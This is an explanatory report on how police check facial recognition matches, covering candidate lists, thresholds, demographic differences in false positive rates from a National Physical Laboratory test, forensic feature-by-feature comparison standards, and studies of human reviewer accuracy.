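# How police check facial recognition matches: manual review, training and safeguards across agencies

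## How a facial recognition search produces candidates for a person to check

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it mostly to identify unknown people in images, such as a man on a shop's CCTV or a woman on doorbell footage. They search the image against a database of photographs of people whose names they already have, and the software returns the most similar faces. A human then has to determine whether any of those faces belongs to the person in the image, first by looking at the photographs and then by finding other evidence.

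British police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live systems that scan people as they walk past a camera. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, traces the idea to the 1960s, when researchers mapped features by hand and could get a computer to recognise about ten faces. In the United Kingdom, police have been able to run face searches since 2013 on the Police National Database, an intelligence system that pools records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and from several other agencies. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of its software reports around 25,000 searches a month. Use is probably still growing. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, and CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026),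 a vendor's article relaying figures from the police inspectorate, gives 291,341 for the year to March 2026.

### From a video frame to a ranked list

A search starts when an investigator takes a still of the unknown person from the footage. The investigator sends this still, called the probe image, to an operator trained in the system, who uploads it.

The software then works in three stages, which the Congressional Research Service lists as detection, feature extraction and comparison. Detection finds a face in the picture, and feature extraction turns that face into a set of numbers called a template. Machine learning has tuned this process so that photographs of the same person should produce similar numbers, even if the light or expression differs, and photographs of different people should produce dissimilar ones. Finally, the software compares the template with those in the gallery,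 the database of known faces, and gives each pair a similarity score.

Errors can occur before the software compares any faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test that the Home Office summarised, records cases in which the software could not find the eyes or picked out a small face in the background. The testers had to inspect 28 unusual results and, where necessary, mark the eyes by hand and search again. Operational images are often worse than those in the test. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that inspectors found users uploading pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

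The gallery also has weaknesses. On the Police National Database, it consists of custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office says there are about 19 million of them, while POST gives a figure of over 16.5 million facial records. Some are very old. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* describes a Scottish case in which officers matched a picture from a messaging app to a custody photograph more than 20 years old. It also reports that Police Scotland found a potential match in only 2% of its retrospective searches.

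That 2% is far below another inspectorate figure in CaraComp's article, that 74% of UK searches returned at least one possible match. Image quality can hardly explain so large a gap. More likely, the 74% covers searches in which the software returned anyone at all, while the 2% covers only those in which a person reviewed the results and thought one might be right.

### Why the list names someone even when the offender is absent

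A facial recognition search returns candidates, who are people in the gallery the software presents as similar to the probe. Two settings determine which candidates it returns: the number to return and the threshold, which is the minimum similarity score a candidate must have. If the operator sets only the number, the software sorts the gallery by score and returns, for example, the top 10, 50 or 200 people.

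If the offender has never been in custody, and so has no photograph in the gallery, the search will still rank someone else's face first, just as it would have ranked the offender's. Every candidate on such a list is a false positive, meaning someone other than the person in the probe image. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, where searches returned up to 200 candidates, a search for a person who was not in the gallery always returned at least one candidate when the testers set no threshold.

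These wrong candidates are also unusually good lookalikes, because the search selects faces for their resemblance to the probe. The best innocent match in a gallery of 16.5 million is roughly a one-in-16.5-million resemblance, whereas someone who notices that two acquaintances look alike is choosing from a few hundred faces. A search across millions of faces can produce a very close likeness by chance, though a reviewer may feel that this is hardly possible. The laboratory also found that most candidates are of the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the probe, so a witness's general description will do little to separate them.

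A threshold helps, since the software can then return an empty list. How much it helps depends on the size of the gallery:

expected false candidates = gallery size × false match rate

The false match rate here is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one in a million. In a search of 16.5 million records, 16,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5, so on average about 16 innocent people pass the threshold. The operator sees about 17 faces, one of them right, if the offender is in the gallery and also passes, or about 16 faces, all of them wrong, if the offender is absent. The operator can't tell from the list alone whether it includes the offender.

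The result is an average, and individual searches vary widely. A face with common features will produce more false candidates than a distinctive one. The formula also counts records, and one person may have several. The laboratory's test gallery held about 180,000 custody images of about 116,000 people, so 16 records might represent a dozen individuals. Even so, an error rate that looks negligible for one comparison matters over 16.5 million comparisons.

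### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the algorithm that the Police National Database was using. The Home Office commissioned the work and published the results on 4 December 2025.

The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The pictures were custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs of the sort an officer might take in the street, ordinary camera shots, and selfies. The testers added the 180,000 real custody images to the gallery, split equally between men and women and among Asian, Black and White people. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not.

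With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two. In the remaining search, the software could not process the image. The pictures were easy to match because all were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes, which is true of hardly any CCTV stills.

The other half of the test, which searched for people who were not in the database, gave more troubling results. The false positive rate here is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

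| False positive rate by person in the probe image | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
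| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| *Right person returned, when in the gallery* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.04% for White people as a whole, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The difference between White people and the other two groups is statistically significant, as is the difference between Black women and Black men. The exact figure for Black women is less certain because it is based on 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The rate also differed by age, at 0.1% for people over 41 and 5.2% for people in their twenties. This suggests that the algorithm gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, so a single threshold is strict for White men and lax for Black women.

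Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives, but the software then missed 8% of the people who were in the gallery. The misses were also uneven across racial groups. The software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

The table also shows why a similarity score is not the probability that a candidate is the person sought. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.75, and 500 of the people sought are in the gallery. About 497 searches will return the right person, and about 65 of the 500 searches for people who are not in the gallery will return only innocent people. If only 100 of the people sought are in the gallery, about 99 searches will return the right person and about 118 will return only innocent people. The software scores faces the same way in both cases, but the chance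 that a candidate is the right person also depends on how many of the people sought are in the gallery, which police usually cannot know.

To estimate who would bear these errors in practice, the laboratory reweighted its results as if police searched for people in the proportions in which they arrest them. White men account for 69% of those arrests and Asian men for 7%. With no threshold, White men made up 47% of the false candidates ranked first and Asian men 19%. At a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 29% and 27%. The threshold reduced the number of false candidates for every group but made their distribution among groups less proportionate to the searches. The test gallery had equal numbers from each group, which the national database is very unlikely to have, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

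Another reason not to apply the table directly to police work is that the national database is some 90 times larger than the one in the test. If false candidates grow in proportion, the 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 becomes about two and a half false candidates in an average search. This extrapolation is crude, and the same doubt about the make-up of the gallery applies, but it suggests that the test's percentages understate how often operators see the wrong face.

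### What has changed since

The laboratory's report does not state which threshold police use. The Home Office says only that "at the operational setting" the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. In the test, it did so in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the operational setting was presumably about 0.80 or lower. The gaps between groups are clear in that range. The Home Office says the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild for a rate of one search in ten for Black women and one in a thousand for White women.

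Part of the problem was that the software was old. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) identifies the algorithm for a new national face-matching service as one from Idemia, another supplier. The government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that testers found settings at which this algorithm showed no statistically significant difference by age, sex or ethnicity. Its performance in practice will depend largely on whether police adopt those settings. Cognitec's algorithm also had a setting that produced no false positives in the test, but police were evidently not using it.

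According to the guide, a trial was due in early 2026. It is unclear whether the new algorithm is now used to search the Police National Database, or whether police have changed the threshold on the old one. Bot Mutiny's account of the inspectorate's November 2026 report still describes an algorithm that is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. For now, it is safest to assume that the problem persists.

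### The checks that follow

The Home Office's response to these findings relies heavily on manual safeguards, which it says reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police have reissued the guidance on them. The laboratory did not test the Home Office's claim, because its evaluation excluded operators' judgement. Its figures describe the candidates shown to the operator, and how many of the false ones go further depends on a series of human checks.

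Someone first has to check whether the probe image shows enough of a face to be worth searching, and whether the software has picked out the right face. In manual review, the operator then compares the probe with the candidates by eye, feature by feature, and either rejects them all or selects one. A second person should then review that choice. In the British procedure, this is normally the investigating officer, who receives the image after the operator has declared a match and so does not judge it blind.

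A candidate who passes both reviews is an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiries but does not by itself justify an arrest. The Home Office treats search results as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to look for corroboration before they act. Corroboration means evidence from outside the search that ties the person to the crime, such as a phone record or a fingerprint. A witness picking the candidate out of a set of photographs is more doubtful corroboration, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the offender's. The people involved should record which image they searched, which candidates came back, who accepted one and why, and what else supported the decision. Auditors and defence lawyers will have to rely on that record to find out how a person became a suspect.

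## Comparing the probe and candidate photographs by eye

Most people can recognise a friend in a poor photograph, but they are much worse at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, which is what a reviewer must do with a candidate list. Forensic practitioners therefore compare the two faces feature by feature, a method called morphological comparison, rather than relying on an overall impression of likeness. They do this within a four-step procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification).

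The fullest public account of this process is the *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US body that drafts standards for forensic work. The guide divides the process into four steps. In analysis, the reviewer decides whether an image is good enough to compare and which features it shows. In comparison, the reviewer notes the similarities and differences between the two faces, and in evaluation, decides how much they matter and forms an opinion. In verification, another person reviews that opinion or repeats the work independently. OSAC says examiners preparing evidence for court should have their work verified, but makes this optional for reviewers producing leads from a candidate list.

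### Judging the probe image first

Resolution, focus, lighting, pose, camera angle and anything covering the face all limit what a reviewer can compare. Gieselman (2022), in *Building a Better Examiner*, adds compression, movement and a wrong aspect ratio. These faults can hide real features or create false ones. Heavy compression can remove a mole or leave a dark block that looks like one, and a stretched picture widens the nose and jaw together. ASTM (2017), the standards organisation, describes a fish-eye effect that makes the centre of the picture seem too close, so noses look unusually large.

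An image can be good enough to search but too poor to compare by eye. The software will usually produce a list even from a poor image, so someone has to be willing to stop the process. Under the New York Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), the facial recognition unit tells the investigator when an image is unsuitable and invites them to submit others. Asking for the original file also helps, because every copy can lose detail. Police arrested Nijeer Parks after a faulty match in which the probe came from a PDF copy of a driving licence left at the scene (King, 2023).

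If the image is usable, the reviewer should describe the face in it before looking at any candidate. A blurred ear can look like several different ears, and a reviewer who has just seen the candidate's ear is likely to see that one. *Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a test case that six examiners from three border and immigration agencies worked on. Two agencies analysed all five images before comparing any. The third compared one unknown face with the reference photograph before analysing the other unknown face, by which time its examiners knew the reference face well. The order made no difference to the result, but Dutot and colleagues recommend analysing every image first.

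### The feature list

Most practitioners use a feature list from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which has published guidance since 2009. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2018) made the list a formal standard. It has 19 components, including skin, hair, eyes, nose, ears, facial lines, scars and alterations such as tattoos, and each is divided into finer details. The ear has nearly twenty entries, and those for the nose include the shape, angle and symmetry of its tip.

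ASTM's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2026) says that people comparing faces "shall" use its list for whatever features are visible. The 2018 edition said that they should. Working through a fixed list makes it harder to stop at the three or four features that agree. The list does not sort faces into types, and OSAC advises against labels such as "Roman nose" because observers disagree about which noses qualify.

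The list runs from the top of the head down, not in order of how useful each feature is. Many people have a broad nose or a square jaw, so these traits can help to rule a candidate out but are weak evidence of a match, especially among the lookalikes on a candidate list. A scar, a particular arrangement of moles or the folds of an ear can distinguish two people who otherwise look alike. In the exercise run by Dutot and colleagues, all six examiners gave the right answer on both comparisons, but none used the strongest category on their scale. They agreed that they would have used it only if they had seen clear distinguishing features, such as facial marks.

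### Which differences have an innocent explanation

Two photographs of the same person always differ somewhere, so the reviewer has to decide which differences matter. OSAC's *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults* (2021) rates each feature's stability under various changes as high (little or no change in the feature), medium (moderate change) or low (the feature may change substantially).

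| Feature | Change of expression | More than five years | Marked weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inner corners of eyes | High | High | High |
| Bridge of nose | High | High | High |
| Tip of nose | Low | Low | Medium |
| Lips | Low | Low | Medium |
| Jawline | High | Medium | Low |
| Rim and inner ridge of ear | High | High | High |
| Ear lobe | High | Medium | Medium |
| Forehead hairline | High | Low | High |
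| Scars | Medium | Medium | High |
| Skin marks | Medium | Low | Medium |

This is why ears matter so much when the gallery photograph is old. Marks are harder to assess than they appear in the table, because "skin marks" covers both acne, which goes away, and moles, which OSAC accepts may last for years. The order in which the photographs were taken also matters. If a scar appears in this week's footage but not in an old custody photograph, the person may have been injured since. A deep scar in the old photograph that is missing from a sharp new image is harder to explain, although make-up or a beard can hide one.

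The ratings are mainly the consensus of practitioners. OSAC's *Validation of the “Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults” document* (2020) lists the lack of a review of the relevant studies as a research gap.

A more serious difficulty is that a determined reviewer can explain away almost any difference. Dutot and colleagues' examiners were sometimes right to discount differences. When the two sets of images showed the same man, three of the six examiners recorded his facial marks as different and three as inconclusive, but all six blamed poor image quality and gave the marks almost no weight. They split the same way over the marks in images of two different men. The marks were no help at that resolution, so the examiners were right to discount them both times. A reviewer who discounted marks only when they counted against the candidate would be using the same explanation dishonestly,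 perhaps without noticing.

### Why reviewers should not measure or overlay faces

Photo-anthropometry compares faces by measuring the distances between points on them. OSAC rules it out for every kind of facial comparison because research has found the results inconsistent and potentially misleading. The main problem is that the proportions of a face in a photograph depend on where the camera was.

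Suppose the tip of a man's nose is 12 cm closer to the camera than his ears. If the camera is 60 cm from his ears, it is 48 cm from the tip of his nose, so his nose appears 60/48 = 1.25 times as large, relative to his ears, as it really is. From 2.4 metres the ratio is 240/228, or about 1.05, so his nose looks 19% larger in the close-up. To correct for this, police would need to know the distance and the properties of the lens, which they rarely do for a shop camera. Low resolution also causes errors. If the pupils are 40 pixels apart, misplacing each point by one pixel can change the measured distance by 5%, which may well be as much as the difference between two people.

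Reviewers can still note that a nose is wide for the face, since the feature list includes relative proportions. But they should not turn that observation into a precise ratio and treat it as proof.

Overlaying one photograph on another, or superimposition, has similar problems. OSAC allows it only alongside morphological comparison, and only when both images are high quality and taken from the same viewpoint. It makes an exception for copies of a single original photograph, as on forged identity documents. An overlay can be very persuasive even when the photographs show different people, because anyone can scale and rotate one picture until the pupils line up. The noses and mouths will then probably be fairly close together too.

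### Stating a conclusion

After the comparison, the reviewer has to express how strongly the images point one way or the other. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions* (2023) sets out five categories: strong support for different sources, support for different sources, inconclusive, support for a common source and strong support for a common source. "Source" here means the person in the picture. The categories correspond to a ratio:

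probability of these observations if the images show one person ÷ probability of these observations if they show two people

A ratio well above one strongly supports a common source, a ratio well below one strongly supports different sources, and a ratio of about one is inconclusive. OSAC attaches no numbers to the categories and bars words such as "identification" and "exclusion" from the scale. The ratio, like a similarity score, is not the probability that the candidate is the offender. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, also says that facial comparison does not provide a positive identification.

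Agencies can describe the same score in different words. Dutot and colleagues describe an exercise with three agencies, each of which had a seven-step scale from +3 for the same person to −3 for different people. All six examiners chose +2 for one comparison and −2 for the other, but two of the agencies call +2 "moderate" support and the third calls it "strong". An investigator reading the reports would reasonably think the third agency was more confident.

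It is also unclear whether reviewers can tell seven grades apart. OSAC permits agencies to subdivide the two "support" categories only if research shows that examiners can apply the finer ones reliably, and it acknowledges that little research exists on how consistently practitioners apply the existing categories. The agreement among the six examiners is encouraging, but it covers only two comparisons, and their agencies belong to a group that meets regularly to align its methods. According to OSAC's *DM SAC Task Group Response to STRP Report 2022-S-0001*, an independent panel split over an earlier draft of the scale, with one view broadly supporting the document and the other rejecting it on scientific and technical grounds.

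An "inconclusive" result should mean that the comparison produces no lead. Investigators should not treat it as a weak match and start making enquiries about the candidate, nor should they treat it as clearing the candidate. They should look for better frames, footage from another camera or the original recording, and then compare again. If they find nothing better, they need to identify the person some other way.

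### No agreed figures for how common features are

To calculate the ratio properly, a reviewer would need to know how often two different people share the features being compared, but most facial features have no agreed figures.

A reviewer might call a resemblance striking whether the shared feature is fairly common or rare, but its rarity can greatly affect the chance that the candidate is the offender. Suppose a search returns 20 candidates and there is an even chance that the offender is one of them. A candidate picked at random from the list then has a 1 in 40 chance of being the offender. The probe clearly shows a mole above the left eyebrow, and this candidate has one in the same place. If one person in ten has such a mole, the chance that the candidate is the offender rises to 20%. If one in a hundred has it, the chance is 72%, and if one in a thousand, 96%. These figures assume that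 the offender's gallery photograph would certainly show the mole.

Knowing how common each feature is would not entirely solve the problem, because features are not independent. If one person in ten has a certain nose and one in ten has a certain chin, the proportion with both is not necessarily one in a hundred. Relatives, for instance, often share several features.

Practitioners answer that they use verbal categories to avoid claiming a precision they lack. If someone gives a number, OSAC requires a full description of the statistical model behind it. Dutot and colleagues accept that the weight an examiner gives a feature depends partly on training and experience. OSAC also points to studies in which trained people compared faces accurately. This is probably the best answer, since a method can work before anyone has measured all its components. But a good average score on test images does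 not show how much weight a single mole in a shop video should carry, or that the reviewer in a particular police force would do as well as the people tested.

Viciano and Capasso (2021) call the working groups' guidance on standardising facial comparison vague. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* warns courts not to certify an unreliable method, as they have done with earlier forensic techniques. OSAC itself describes image comparison as subjective and says that if a scale has no relevant validity studies, this should be stated.

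### A worked comparison

In an invented case, a camera above a shop till records a man taking a phone from the counter. The investigator submits a grainy still with about 40 pixels between the eyes. The man is wearing a cap and talking, and his head is turned so that his left ear is visible. One candidate's booking photograph (the American term for a custody photograph) is ten years old.

The reviewer begins with the video and leaves the candidate list closed. She finds a second usable frame and notes that the cap hides the hairline and the high camera distorts the length of the face. A dark spot stays in the same place on the left cheek in both frames as the man moves, so it is probably a real mark and not a compression fault. The ear lobe seems to join the cheek directly, but she can't be sure.

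She then opens the booking photograph. Both faces have a broad nose, straight eyebrows and a square chin, but many men share these traits. The face in the still is fuller, which weight gain could explain. The mouth is a different shape, but the man in the still is talking. The candidate has no spot on his cheek in the booking photograph, though he could have developed a mole in the ten years since. His ear lobe hangs free, which might be an important difference, but the still is too coarse to rely on. She therefore records the comparison as inconclusive and asks for the shop's original recording.

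The original is sharper and shows that the earlobe is attached and that the ear's inner ridge is shaped differently from the candidate's. Ten years of ageing, a change of expression or extra weight should have little effect on that ridge, and the camera angle does not explain the difference. She reports support for the view that the photographs show different people, and the investigator drops the candidate.

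Her colleague starts with the booking photograph and notices the nose and chin. Then he turns to the still and sees a free-hanging earlobe in the blur. He attributes the fuller face to weight and the spot to compression, without checking another frame. He resizes the booking photograph until the pupils line up, finds that the noses do too, and writes "match". His explanations could be right, but he decided what to look for after seeing the candidate and explained away every difference, so nothing in the pictures could have changed his mind.

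### Edited images, sketches and lookalikes

All of this assumes that the probe is a photograph of the unknown person, but some police have searched with other images. On 28 April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was partly covered and heavily pixelated, and a search produced no useful candidates. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson. They picked someone from the resulting list, and officers eventually arrested him. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, opens with this case.

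The full text, which the AI Incident Database (2019) reproduces, also describes how New York detectives altered probes. They pasted in lips from a picture of a model found online, replaced closed eyes with a stranger's open ones, and used a cloning tool to create a missing cheek and chin. The software cannot distinguish the suspect's features from the added ones, so it may give a high score to a candidate who resembles the additions.

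Other departments allowed searches with artists' sketches. In a 2013 study that the report cites, researchers searched 10,000 images with sketches and asked for the top 200 candidates. The right person was on the list between 4.1% and 6.7% of the time, compared with 2% if the 200 had been picked at random.

Current standards separate preparing an image for the search from judging the result. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) accepts that manual processing can help with a poor image, but it requires the reviewer to compare the candidates with the original, unedited image and to keep notes and audit trails. New York's 2026 policy, which is the department's own account of its practice rather than an independent check, says that staff adjust probes only by correcting the brightness, cropping or rotating.

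Comparing the candidate with the original photograph exposes edits such as a pasted mouth or an invented chin. This check doesn't work for a sketch, because there is no original photograph and the reviewer can only compare the candidate with a drawing of what a witness remembered. Requiring the check would not by itself have prevented the Harrelson search either. The detectives believed that their candidate matched the man in the pharmacy, not the actor. But the picture of that man was partly hidden and so badly pixelated that there was very little to compare, and they should have stopped at the analysis step.

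## How often a reviewer working alone gets it wrong

In laboratory tests, untrained people make a mistake on about half of the candidate lists they check, and specialist examiners on about three in ten. Both figures come from a study of the Australian Passport Office, where staff use facial recognition to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. Much like police reviewers, the staff compare one photograph with a handful of lookalikes and decide whether any is the same person.

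### Eight faces from a million passports

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave participants a passport photograph and the eight most similar faces that a Cognitec algorithm had found in a database of more than a million. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest match with an older photograph of the person in the passport photograph. Participants had to pick that person or say that nobody on the list matched. All the photographs met passport standards, but the two photographs of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average.

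In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults and 39.0% of those for children, whose faces change faster. The second experiment compared 48 untrained students and members of the public with 24 passport officers, who checked such lists as part of their job, and seven specialist examiners, who investigated suspected fraud. Each person judged 180 lists, with up to 18 seconds for each. Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50%. The untrained group scored 47.6%, the passport officers 48.1% and the examiners 69.1%.

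These scores combine mistakes with very different consequences. When the person sought is not on the list, anyone the reviewer picks is innocent. When the person is on the list, picking someone else puts an innocent person under suspicion and misses the right one, while picking nobody only loses a lead.

David White, the study's lead author, wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time. The 2015 paper describes errors as about equally common whether or not the right person was on the list, and it reports how far the examiners improved on each kind of mistake. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the separate rates:

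| Estimated share of lists | Untrained people | Specialist examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Right person absent, reviewer picks someone | 52% | 27% |
| Right person present, reviewer picks someone else | 28% | 8% |
| Right person present, reviewer picks nobody | 25% | 25% |

The estimates could be off by several points, but the paper confirms that examiners missed the right person as often as everyone else did and were more accurate only because they picked fewer wrong people. Avoiding wrong picks is the more important skill in police work. Even so, examiners seem to have picked someone from about a quarter of the lists that contained only innocent people.

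Newer results are broadly similar. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that, on the same kind of test, students scored 46%, examiners 69% and seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability with faces, 76%. The difference between the examiners and the super-recognisers was not statistically significant. The examiners' score is so close to the 2015 one that some of the same people may have contributed to both scores, so it only weakly confirms the earlier result.

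### Longer lists and closer lookalikes

Police often look through many more than eight faces. The Italian police system always returns 50, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026). In Michigan, the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams returned 243.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how the length of a candidate list affects inexperienced and experienced reviewers. The experienced group worked as face examiners for the Australian government, and judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With 100 candidates, both groups picked more wrong people, found fewer of the right ones, and were slower and less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and participants who searched without success then guessed.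 A reviewer who recognises nobody in a long list therefore has reason to be wary of going back to pick the closest match.

A shorter list may leave out the right person because the software ranked them too low. This risk is small when the probe image is good. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software ranked the right person first in almost every search. With a poor CCTV still, cutting the list from 100 to 10 could leave out more offenders.

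The layout of the candidate list may also affect how often reviewers make mistakes. Naser and colleagues had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds and then look for it among 50. When the right person was not on the list, participants made fewer wrong picks if they saw a large group of faces on each screen than if they saw four or one at a time. The test relied partly on memory and most of the faces were computer-generated, so it is weak evidence for redesigning a police system.

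Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. People did worse with the newer lists, whether or not the right person was on them, because the wrong candidates were closer lookalikes. The 2015 error rates come from a now very old algorithm, so they may understate how often reviewers make mistakes with lists from current software.

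Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, measured a similar effect with four current commercial algorithms. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of high-quality portraits each. Nine of the pairs showed two different people whom one of the algorithms had scored as similar. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of these pairs when the scores would pass only a fairly loose threshold (a false match rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000), and 21% when the scores would pass a strict one (between one in 100,000 and one in a million). At the strict threshold, the volunteers' error rate also differed almost twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own.

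A strict threshold is still worth having. Of every million comparisons between different people, 900 would score in the looser band and nine in the stricter one. At the error rates seen in the study, volunteers would wrongly accept about 77 of the 900 and two of the nine. These error rates are probably too high, because the researchers used the closest lookalikes in each band. But a reviewer is more than twice as likely to accept a wrong candidate from the stricter band as one from the looser band.

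### Specialists against students and algorithms

The fullest comparison of different kinds of reviewer used pairs of photographs instead of lists. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people on 20 pairs, 12 of the same person and eight of two different people. The photographs were taken with a good camera, indoors and outdoors, and showed faces roughly from the front. The researchers chose pairs that earlier participants and algorithms had found very difficult. Students did the test in one sitting. Everyone else had three months, and the facial examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools.

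Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Group | People tested | Median AUC, working alone | Share who beat 95% of students | Median AUC, judgements combined |
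|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 1.00 (four people) |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 0.98 (ten people) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 1.00 (three people) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | 0.97 (ten people) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – | 0.88 (ten people) |

AUC depends only on the order in which someone ranks the pairs, so an AUC of 0.93 does not mean that examiners were wrong 7% of the time. A reviewer who rated every pair two points too high might rank them perfectly but still accept several wrong people.

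The facial specialists did better than the fingerprint examiners and the students, but the differences among the three specialist groups were not statistically significant. Scores also varied widely within each group. At least one examiner, one reviewer and one super-recogniser scored below the median student, while every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. A police force can therefore learn rather little about one person's accuracy from their job title, even though it is some guide to the group's average. White told Medical Xpress (2018) that a single examiner commonly presents a face identification in court.

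Recent research supports this ranking of the groups. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, Noyes (2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on pairs of faces in which one wore a mask, and both groups did better than the control participants. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) summarises the research as showing that examiners consistently outperform the general population, but that only some groups of reviewers do. This matters for police because reviewers handle most candidate lists.

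### Combining independent judgements

Phillips and colleagues also averaged the ratings that different people gave the same pair. Two facial reviewers together reached 0.93, the same as a typical examiner alone. Three super-recognisers or four examiners reached a median of 1. Ten students reached only 0.88, so adding more people did not make up for a lack of skill.

The researchers then averaged one person's ratings with an algorithm's. The best of their four algorithms, from 2017, scored 0.96 alone. Combined with a single examiner, it reached a median of 1, better than two examiners together. Adding an algorithm from 2016 helped about as much as adding a second examiner, and adding one from 2015 didn't help. People and algorithms probably make different mistakes, so averaging their ratings cancels more errors than averaging the ratings of two people who have learned the same method.

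Police searches do not necessarily benefit from this effect. In the experiment, each examiner rated the pairs without knowing the algorithm's scores, whereas a reviewer who sees a candidate's score may be swayed by it. The algorithm also selects candidates because they score highly, so its scores are less useful for telling the right one from the rest. A second algorithm might help more. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that agencies combine judgements in this way.

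### Why strangers' faces are hard

People have seen their friends from many angles and in many moods over the years, so they know which differences to ignore in a bad photograph. With a stranger, they have only the picture. Megreya (2008) argues that people treat unfamiliar faces as "images" or "simple visual patterns", and process them much as they process upside-down faces. A reviewer can easily mistake one person for two when the camera or lighting changes, or two people for one when their hair and the lighting are similar.

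Two standard tests summarised by Merino and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on the photographs being compared. In the Glasgow test (2010), 300 untrained people compared clear frontal photographs, with both pictures of the same person taken in a single session, and were right 89.9% of the time. In the Kent test (2018), 60 untrained people compared pictures taken months apart, with varied pose, lighting and expression, and were right 66% of the time. The Kent test is closer to police work, where the pictures nearly always come from different occasions.

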